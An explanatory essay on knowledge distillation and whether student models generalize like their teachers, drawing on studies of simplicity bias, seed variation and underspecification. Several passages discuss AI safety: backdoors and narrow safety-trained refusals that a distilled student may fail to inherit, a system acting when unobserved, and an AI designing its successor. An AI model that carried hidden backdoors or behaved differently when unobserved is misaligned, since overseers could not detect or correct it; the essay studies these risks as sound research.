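# Shared initialization, architecture similarity and whether students generalize like their teachers

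## Teachers, students and the question of agreement on unfamiliar inputs

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers adopted it to make models smaller. A large network, or an average over many networks, can be too slow or too expensive to run for many users, and a small network that imitates it often performs nearly as well. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) adds two further uses: combining several specialist models in one, and teaching a model behaviour that at first required extra context in the prompt. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as recent language models whose developers used one form of distillation after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model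 learns to predict text.

A student learns from a finite set of inputs, but people will later give it others. Some will be off-distribution, meaning of a kind that was absent or very rare in its training data. Training doesn't directly determine what the student does with these. A common reason for optimism is that teacher and student learn in similar ways, so the student will probably do what the teacher would have done. But "similar" can mean several different things, from having identical starting weights to having some overlap in training text.

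### What the student learns from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given a prompt $x$ and the part of the response already written, $y_{<t}$. We write $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers in the network that determine its outputs, to lower a loss, which measures how far the student is from its target.

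In hard-label distillation the student receives only the text or labels that the teacher produced. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for machine translation: train a teacher, run it over the whole training set, then train the student on the resulting translations as if people had written them. With $\hat{y}$ for the teacher's output, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log p_S(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

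and it is low when the student gives a high probability to exactly that text. One text is a thin slice of a teacher, though. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments the chosen translation carried, on average, only 1.3% of the probability that the teacher spread over all possible translations.

Soft-label distillation uses the whole spread. At each position in a text from a fixed dataset, the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

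$$L_{\text{soft}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The standard argument for soft labels comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). An image classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but still many times more than to "carrot", and such ratios among the wrong answers carry a lot of information about how the classifier generalizes. These probabilities can be as small as one in a million or one in a billion, so Hinton and colleagues flatten both models' distributions before matching them, by dividing the raw scores by a "temperature" above 1.

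Both methods have the student practise on text that it did not write. When it later writes for itself, an early slip can leave it partway through a response unlike anything in the data, and Song and Zheng point out that fixed teacher responses give no direct guidance at many such places. They cite a worst-case result from imitation learning: a small error $\epsilon$ on the expert's path can grow into a total cost gap of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation is the usual remedy. The student writes the response, and the teacher scores it token by token:

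$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Li and colleagues use this form. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, put the teacher's distribution first in their basic version but treat the order as a setting to choose by task. When the student's distribution comes first, the loss most heavily penalizes tokens that the student favours but to which the teacher gives little probability. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), which applies the method between different model families, describes the effect as pushing the student towards the teacher's behaviour "in every state the student finds itself in", although each of those states begins with a prompt from the training set.

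### Many rules fit the same prompts

Suppose a bank's assistant handles transfer requests, and the teacher refuses any transfer that the account holder has not confirmed. The student trains on 5,000 requests, in which every unconfirmed transfer is for more than 1,000 dollars and every confirmed one is for less. A student that refuses all transfers above 1,000 dollars would give the same answer as the teacher on all 5,000.

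| Request | Occurs in training? | Teacher (checks confirmation) | Student (checks amount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars, confirmed | yes | pays | pays |
| 5,000 dollars, unconfirmed | yes | refuses | refuses |
| 40 dollars, unconfirmed | no | refuses | pays |
| 5,000 dollars, confirmed | no | pays | refuses |

The hard-label loss is the same under both rules, so further training on these requests may not move the student from one to the other, however long it continues. Many other rules also fit the training data. If a request has 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible requests. If training fixes the answers to 5,000 of them, the other 1,043,576 remain free, so $2^{1{,}043{,}576}$ rules match the teacher perfectly in training.

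Soft labels can shrink this set. If the teacher's probability of refusing varies with how clearly the customer confirmed, a student that uses only the amount cannot reproduce those probabilities. Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher on all ten handwritten digits, then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 test images of 3s wrong. After they raised its built-in bias towards answering "3", a single number in the network, it got 98.6% of them right. Presumably it had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. However, they chose the size of the correction by its effect on the test set, including the 3s. And when the student's training images were only 7s and 8s, 13.2% of its test answers were wrong even after a similar correction. A student can therefore learn from soft labels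 about kinds of input missing from its training set, but how much it learns depends on which inputs the set contains.

On-policy training helps less in the bank's case than one might hope, because none of the 5,000 requests involves a small unconfirmed transfer. The student would write its own reasoning about each request and the teacher would score every token, but the scores would cover such a transfer only if the student happened to make one up in its reasoning.

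### The reply from similar learning

Nobody expects a neural network to learn a random member of that enormous set of rules, most of which would give essentially random answers to unfamiliar requests. Every learning method has an inductive bias, which is whatever in the method, apart from the data, favours some ways of extending the data over others. The reply to the finite-prompt problem is that teacher and student have much the same inductive bias, so they will extend the same examples in the same way. If the bias gives one rule a very high probability, two separate learners will usually both learn it. Hinton and colleagues were already confident of something like this in 2015, when they wrote that one can train the small model "to generalize in the same way as the large model".

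The teacher and student do not learn from the same examples, because the teacher was not trained on its own outputs. It may have learned the confirmation rule because its training data contained many small unconfirmed transfers. A student with the same inductive bias that saw no such cases could reasonably learn a rule based on the amount instead. The reply therefore holds only if the teacher's answers on the student's prompts are enough to lead a learner of that kind to the teacher's rule, which is a stronger premise than similarity between the learners.

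Whether they are enough matters most when one AI system must pass something on to the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and argues that this trend, taken far enough, points to a system that designs its own successor. It adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Tom's Hardware, covering the document's release on June 4, reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase. It also quotes a warning that the rare misalignment in today's models could keep "growing more frequent but less understood".

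Developers who trust one system's values may want a successor of a different design to share them. They cannot copy the weights, so the obvious approach is to train the successor on the old system's outputs. But values here are dispositions, meaning what a system would do in a given kind of situation, even one that has never come up. One of the dispositions the developers care about most is what the system would do if it could act unobserved, and ordinary prompts seldom give it that chance.

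### What "shared initialization" can mean

Arguments for the reply often lean on shared initialization, a phrase with at least three meanings.

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and a number called the seed determines them. Two models have the same random start if they began with identical random weights, even if they later trained on different data. A random start contains no knowledge. At most, it makes training more likely to reach one solution than others that fit equally well.

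A teacher and student have much more in common when developers fine-tune both from the same base model, because they share whatever pretraining left in the weights, including tendencies in how they generalize. Two of the models that Li and colleagues study, R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, are related in this way. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning (training by reward).

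A student can also start at or near the teacher's final weights. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, built a dial for this, setting the student's starting weights to

$$\theta_S = \lambda\,\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R$$

where $\theta_T$ are the teacher's weights after training and $\theta_R$ is a fresh random draw. At $\lambda = 1$ the student simply is the teacher, and agrees with it on every possible input before distillation has begun, which is no evidence at all about how similar learners generalize. Stanton and colleagues ran a separate test in which the student began from the teacher's *initial* weights, and starting near the end of the teacher's training had a very different effect from starting at its beginning.

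All three kinds of shared initialization require two sets of weights that correspond one to one. If the successor has a different design, its weights don't correspond this way, so none of the three can apply. Any remaining similarity has to come from architecture or data.

Two models share an architecture if they have the same plan of layers and connections, even if their weights started from separate random draws. They share data if they trained on the same or heavily overlapping material. In practice the two go together. For example, Agarwal and colleagues used student models with between 77 million and 800 million weights and a teacher with about 3 billion. All belong to the T5 family and were pretrained on the same datasets, so they share data and a general plan but no weights.

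In distillation experiments by Li and colleagues, a common training history seems to explain the student's results better than common weights do. The student was JustRL-1.5B, and the first teacher was R1-Distill-1.5B, the model from which the student had been made by reinforcement learning. The student's mathematics scores fell almost exactly to their level before the reinforcement learning. Shared weights could explain that result, but the scores fell to the same level, along nearly the same path, when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B. This is a larger model of the same family whose weights cannot line up with the student's, and it initially scored slightly higher than the student. Both training and testing used competition-style mathematics, so the experiments leave open what either teacher would have passed on about anything else.

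### Agreement, fidelity and chance

The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Over $n$ inputs, with $a_T$ and $a_S$ for the answers that teacher and student rate most probable,

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{a_T(x_i) = a_S(x_i)\}$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match those of its own teacher. The agreement rate between the two is one measure of it, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence is another, which also registers differences in confidence. Accuracy is a separate matter, since it compares a model with the correct answers. Stanton and colleagues insist on the distinction because the two can pull apart: a student that outscores its teacher must, on some questions, have failed to copy it.

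Accurate models often agree simply because each is usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) calls a model independent if the questions it gets right are a random subset whose size is set by its accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right, and so give the same answer, on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs. Both are wrong on another 1%, where their answers may or may not match. They therefore agree on between 81% and 82% of inputs, even if they have nothing in common except being good at the task. The minimum agreement is 25% when both models are 50% accurate and about 98% when both are 99% accurate.

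If two models' errors aren't independent, their agreement can be much higher than independence would predict, but for accurate models it can't be much lower. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set out the bounds: models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ must disagree on between $|e_1 - e_2|$ and $e_1 + e_2$ of inputs (or 1, if the sum is larger). Two models at 90% accuracy must therefore agree on between 80% and 100% of inputs, regardless of how they work internally, so an agreement rate of 85% is much less impressive than it sounds. Stanton and colleagues give a case where the raw agreement rate is misleading. Three unrelated models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. Yet it would be wrong to call the middle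 model a better distillation of the strongest, since neither of the weaker models learned from it.

One control is to distil a second student by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher, then measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees about as often as the real student does, the real student's agreement reflects general competence rather than copying. Goel and colleagues instead adjust the agreement rate for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

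Neither remedy helps with inputs that are missing from the test set. Klabunde and colleagues warn that a high similarity score on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy, and that off-distribution inputs tend to amplify existing differences. If small unconfirmed transfers and large confirmed ones together make up one request in ten thousand, the bank's student agrees with its teacher on 99.99% of requests even though it has the wrong rule.

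## When a shared learning bias implies agreement

The bank's student learned to check the amount, but training involves random choices, and another run on the same 5,000 requests might have produced a student that checks for confirmation. To state the reply from similar learning precisely, we can treat training as a random draw of a function, meaning a complete set of answers to all possible inputs. The training data and the inductive bias determine how likely each function is. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) describe training this way in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, where the randomness can come from the starting weights, the order of the data or the choice of training examples.

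For an input $x$, let $p(y|x)$ be the share of the teacher's possible training runs that end in a model answering $y$, and let $q(y|x)$ be the same for the student. These are frequencies over many runs, which can differ from the confidence a single model attaches to its answer. If the two draws are independent, the probability that teacher and student give the same answer is

$$A(x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\,q(y|x)$$

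Jiang and colleagues use a special case, in which two runs of one procedure answer a yes-or-no question. If a share $p$ of runs answer yes, two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Here is the formula applied to the 40-dollar unconfirmed transfer, with invented frequencies:

| Teacher's runs (refuse / pay) | Student's runs (refuse / pay) | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 |
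| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34 |

If two learners each give either answer at $x$ with probability 0.5, they are exactly alike but agree only half the time, because their shared bias favors neither answer. A shared bias therefore implies agreement only if it is also strong at $x$. For two identical learners to agree 99% of the time on a yes-or-no question, each must give the same answer in about 99.5% of its runs. If the two learners favor opposite answers, they agree less than half the time.

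In practice a developer has one teacher, which has already finished training, so $p$ puts all its weight on that teacher's answer $a_T$. The sum then reduces to $q(a_T|x)$, the share of student runs that end in the same answer. The reply works if the student's data and bias lead almost every run to this teacher's answer.

### Networks favour simple functions

There is good evidence that training runs reach some of the functions that fit the data much more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can express almost all of them. They set its weights at random up to ten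 billion times, without training it, and counted how often each function came up. A formula that closely fits their counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, whereas if all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation $K(f)$, based on how far a compression method can shrink the list of 128 answers. They argue that the probability of a function obeys

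$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling on a function's probability. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training has the same bias as random weights. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data.) They trained a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, each time on 10,000 images and from new random weights, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs. They also used an approximation for very wide networks to estimate which answers random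 weights would give if they already fit the training images, and the same few tens of sets dominated.

These networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average. With only two possible answers, two networks disagree when exactly one is wrong, so two runs would disagree on at most 3.76% of the images on average. That supports the reply for ordinary inputs. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and in nearly all cases of agreement both networks were correct. This is little evidence about inputs where the training data leave the answer open.

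The strength of the bias also matters. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, returned to functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, training networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and testing them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among all functions that fit the training half does no better than chance on the other half. In one type of network, the researchers weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, and the network then did much worse on simple targets. Its simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times likelier than the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity.

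### Which similarity sets the bias

Two models need similar architectures to share this bias, even in details that may look minor. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions that many kinds of network compute with random weights. The activation function, a simple operation that each unit applies to its total input, had a large effect. With ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, nearly every random network computed a simple function, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width made no difference, so a student narrower than its teacher may still share the bias.

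GPT-2, an early language model, showed similar effects. With random weights and a single random token as a prompt, it produced rather simple sequences. Replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, and replacing it with ReLU made them simpler.

In their most relevant experiment, Teney and colleagues trained different networks on the same ambiguous data. Each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and the correct output was a number that rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so a network could fit the data by reading either one. They then tested the networks on images where the two no longer matched. Networks with a bias towards low complexity had relied on the colour, the easier feature. Those that favoured medium complexity did best at reading the digit. So a teacher and student with different activation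 functions could fit the same training images but give different answers on images where the colour and digit did not match.

Two networks that are equally biased toward simplicity can still give different answers. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search to design activation functions for particular tasks. On one set of images, networks with these functions and networks with ReLU reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity. A single complexity score leaves out much of what makes two inductive biases alike.

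None of this requires teacher and student to share any weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes architecture and initialization as together defining a prior, which gives each function a probability before training. Initialization here means the method for drawing random starting weights, so two models can share it and still start from different weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that changing the method had very little effect in their ReLU network.

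The training method also matters, because gradient descent does not sample exactly at random from the networks that fit the training data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strict version of the random-sampling idea "likely false for real-world neural networks". In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue for a looser version, in which long training approaches a modified form of the random-sampling distribution, restricted by which solutions gradient descent can easily reach.

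*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with random sampling of networks that fit the training data, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical random network that fitted them all classified 28.5% of test images correctly, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the random network reached 75.0% and gradient descent 88.5%. The gap also shrank with more data in the paper's other network designs. A student has little or no data about off-distribution inputs, so the details of the training method may matter most there, although this extrapolates from small image classifiers.

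### A guarantee for typical inputs

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove something close to the reply. Suppose that a small network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, can compute the teacher's function. The student is a larger ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights chosen at random from all those that reproduce the teacher's answers on $n$ random prompts. Then, with high probability, the share of new prompts on which the student departs noticeably from the teacher is at most of order

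$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

leaving aside constants and logarithms. The reason is that a large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, since many of its spare weights can vary without much effect on the output. These versions far outnumber the fitting networks that generalize badly.

This result doesn't depend on the teacher's weights, architecture or training data. The student only needs to be large enough to contain a small network that does what the teacher does, which is a weaker requirement than the reply assumed. For a complicated teacher, though, the bound can guarantee nothing. If $w$ is 100, $d$ is 5, $W$ is 1,000 and $D$ is 10, it falls below 100% only after 5 million prompts. The bound is also an average over prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so a student can satisfy it and still differ from the teacher on every input of some rare kind.

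### The student sees only the teacher's answers

Teacher and student can have identical biases and still draw from different distributions, because they learn from different data. The formula that Mingard and colleagues used in 2020 for random sampling makes this easy to see. Let $S$ be the student's prompts together with the teacher's answers. For a function $f$ that fits all of them,

$$P(f|S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

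where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that don't fit get zero. So the data eliminate some functions and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged.

Now let $t$ be the teacher's function and $r$ a simpler one that gives the same answers on every prompt in $S$. If both are close to the ceiling in the simplicity bound, their odds are

$$\frac{P(t|S)}{P(r|S)} = \frac{P(t)}{P(r)} \approx 2^{-a(K(t)-K(r))}$$

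If $a$ is 1 and the teacher's function $t$ takes 20 more bits to describe than $r$, the student is about a million times more likely to learn $r$ than $t$. The teacher did not learn $r$ because its training data contained examples that ruled it out, but the student never sees those examples. More prompts on which $t$ and $r$ agree do not change the odds, but a single prompt on which they differ would rule out $r$.

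The default extension of a teacher's answers is the function that the learning bias makes most likely given those answers. A student that shares the teacher's bias should agree with the teacher wherever the teacher's behaviour matches the default extension, even if that behaviour is odd. The student should disagree where special training made the teacher behave differently, and a stronger shared bias makes this disagreement more reliable.

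The coloured digits illustrate both cases. If a teacher with a bias towards low complexity has learned to read the colour, a student of the same design trained on its answers to images where colour and digit match should also learn to read the colour. The two will then make the same mistakes on images where colour and digit don't match. But if someone retrains the teacher on images with random colours until it reads the digit, its answers to the matching images stay much the same, so a new student trained on them should still learn to read the colour. Teacher and student then disagree, although their architectures are identical. In this way, a 0.9 / 0.1 teacher can produce a 0.3 / 0.7 student.

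The 2025 experiments by Mingard and colleagues support the same conclusion. When a network with the usual strong bias was trained on half of a target function's outputs, the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target. If the target is a teacher, the student will tend to leave out the teacher's exceptions.

Suppose the bank's developers also trained the teacher to pay any transfer whose reference field contains a certain code. If the code never occurs in the student's 5,000 requests, nearly every simple rule that fits those requests ignores the code. Researchers call a deliberately planted exception like this a backdoor, but safety training can have the same structure. If developers took a model that tends to do whatever users ask and trained it to refuse in a few narrow situations, its ordinary answers would show the tendency but not the exceptions.

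Including a few examples of the exception may not be enough to teach it to the student. Madhow and Wang extend their theorem to training sets in which some answers depart from the underlying rule. The student has to reproduce those answers too, but if they are few enough, it still follows the rule on most other inputs. It can treat the odd examples as isolated cases, though this is less likely if they share an obvious feature, such as the bank's code, because a short rule then covers all of them.

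The argument applies most directly to hard labels. Soft labels can reveal a difference between $t$ and $r$ even on prompts where both give the same top answer, as they seem to have done for the student that had never seen a 3. The agreement formula also assumes that the two training runs are independent once their data are fixed. Sharing a random initialization breaks that assumption, and a theorem about single gradient steps gives one reason to expect such a student to move towards its teacher even on unrelated data. If the two share a pretrained base model, the relevant prior is no longer that of random weights, since pretraining has already made some functions much easier to reach than others. A behaviour that would be a complicated exception for an untrained network might be a natural default for a pretrained one. The simplicity experiments described here started from random weights,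 so they can't show how often this happens.

### What a clean test can rule out

A developer who worries about such differences can compare the two models on new prompts. Suppose the models agree on all of 10,000 prompts drawn at random from some source. If they disagree on a share $r$ of all prompts from that source, the probability of this result is $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.03%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than about 0.03% of prompts from that source.

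That is reassuring about typical prompts. But a situation that makes up one prompt in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing among the 10,000 at all:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

Even if the two models disagreed every time the situation arose, the test would find no disagreement about 99% of the time. The developer would need about 3 million random prompts to have a 95% chance of including the situation at least once. The situation would arise about ten times a day for an assistant that handles 10 million requests daily.

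If the student's 10,000 training prompts come from the same source, there is also about a 99% chance that none of them includes the situation, in which case the student falls back on the default extension. So the situation's rarity causes the disagreement and also makes the test likely to miss it. A larger sample doesn't help if the source never produces the situation, as when no prompt gives a model a real chance to act unobserved.

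## Repeated training runs of one model design

If training is a random draw, we can measure directly how strongly it favours an answer by repeating it many times and counting how often that answer appears. Several groups have done this, changing little besides the seed. Their experiments are a very favourable test for the reply from similar learning, because the runs share the same architecture, training method and data, whereas a student usually learns from different data than its teacher did. A student does have one advantage over a second run, because it is trained on its own teacher's answers, which may contain information about the particular solution the teacher reached.

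### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights, so they shared a base model as well as a design. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer, which turns BERT's output into one of three labels (the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither).

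The ordinary test had 9,815 examples from the same source as the training data, and all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, a pair of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples. If their errors were independent, models with this accuracy would agree on only about 71% to 73%, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the agreement. There were 6,526 examples that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong.

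McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that use shortcuts. The broadest shortcut is word overlap, which means answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. This gives the wrong answer when the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On these swaps, the best of the 100 models got 66% right and the worst got 0%.

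HANS counts only two answers, "implies" and "does not imply", so those two models disagreed on 66% of the swaps, more than the 50% expected if both had guessed at random. Yet their scores on the ordinary test differed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

### What separates stable cases from unstable ones

HANS has 30 kinds of sentence pair, and on most of them the runs were far more consistent. Some examples, with the lowest, average and highest accuracy among the 100 models:

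| First sentence | Second sentence | Does the shortcut work? | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tourists by the actor called the authors. | The tourists called the authors. | yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. | The secretaries saw the actors. | yes | 72% | 83% | 92% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | no | 0% | 1% | 4% |
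| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | no | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | no | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | no | 14% | 41% | 70% |

McCoy and colleagues sort the 30 kinds into six categories and describe five of them as reasonably consistent. In the three where a shortcut gives the right answer, every model scored at least 93%. Results on the passive sentences in the third row are also stable, because all 100 models got nearly all of them wrong. This supports the reply, since one run's mistakes would have predicted another's. Some variation doesn't show up in the category averages, however. The "unless" sentences belong to a category that counts as consistent, with overall scores between 3% and 24%.

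The runs agree when the shortcut and the grammar give the same answer, or when nothing the models have learned is strong enough to override the shortcut. They differ when some runs have partly learned to override it and others haven't. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since an average near 0% or 100% leaves little room for spread. An average in the middle allows a wide spread but doesn't guarantee one, as the second row shows. By the agreement formula, two runs could agree on as few as 52% of the pairs in a row that averages 41%.

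McCoy and colleagues suspect that a network like BERT is about equally likely to learn any of many solutions to the training task, so the seed effectively determines which one it learns. They suggest using models with stronger inductive biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. Better coverage would help in distillation too, but the developer has to know which prompts to add, and the ordinary test did not reveal that subject-object swaps were a problem.

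### A new pretraining run

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the models would vary even more if someone repeated the pretraining as well. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made this possible to check by pretraining BERT 25 times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. They fine-tuned each of the 25 models several times and compared pairs. An appendix to their paper gives these average agreement rates:

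| Test | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| All of HANS | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS pairs on which the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Sellam and colleagues stress that the gap is wider on HANS. But in both the first and last rows, a new pretraining run raises the rate of disagreement by roughly half (from 6.4% to 9.9%, and from 11.7% to 18.1%). The absolute gap is wider on the harder pairs because the models already disagreed more on them.

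Much of the agreement in the last row probably comes from models making the same mistakes. The 100 models of McCoy and colleagues averaged only 28%, 5% and 13% accuracy on the three categories in that row. Accuracy on these pairs still varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

Models from the same pretraining run share their random initial weights, their data order and all the changes that training made to those weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these factors for models with a billion weights by comparing how often each model refused each of a large set of prompts. The refusal patterns of two models correlated at 0.984 if they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 if they came from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 if the data differed too. In a smaller comparison, sharing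 only the random initial weights made no detectable difference (0.822, against 0.823 for sharing neither the initial weights nor the data order). So at least for refusals, starting from the same pretrained model made models more alike than starting from the same random weights.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

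They contrast this with a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relies on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Retraining it should produce the same fault. With underspecification, the data don't determine which rule the model learns, so a new seed can produce a different fault or none.

For their vision experiments, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times from different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A model's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated one. Scores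 varied less under other changes, such as altered brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

D'Amour and colleagues also measured how often pairs of models disagreed on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 50.9% of these images, compared with on 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

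The 49% agreement on ObjectNet still reflects a good deal of shared bias. The models averaged 25.9% accuracy, so two of them could both be right on at most about 26% of the images. They must therefore have given the *same wrong answer* on at least 23%, and errors scattered at random over a hundred or more kinds of object would rarely match. The shared bias persisted on unfamiliar images, but it was too weak for one model's answers to predict another's well.

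The researchers repeated the test with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Pairs of copies disagreed on 25.3% of ObjectNet images and 9.4% of comparable ordinary images. The common base model may explain part of the improvement, but BiT was also trained on far more data and was much more accurate. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

The medical case involved ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in their random starting weights at the fine-tuning stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and D'Amour and colleagues tested the models on a fifth. Performance varied more between models on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of new-camera images did not easily explain the extra variation. Two models whose stated probabilities matched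 the actual rate of disease almost equally well on the four familiar cameras differed clearly on the fifth.

### Whether larger models vary less

BERT and ResNet-50 are tiny by current standards, and larger models might converge on the same solution. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best public resource for checking this. It contains ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with seeds that change both the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers have since used such runs to study measures of internal similarity and trait transmission between models. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size, where training became unstable.

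Their individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here $A$ is the agreement rate and $C$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa reached about 0.7 early in training. The researchers suspect that all the models were then giving the same wrong default answer. The models became less alike as they learned the task, and kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four options, if each model spreads its answers evenly over them, $C$ is 25% and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of questions.

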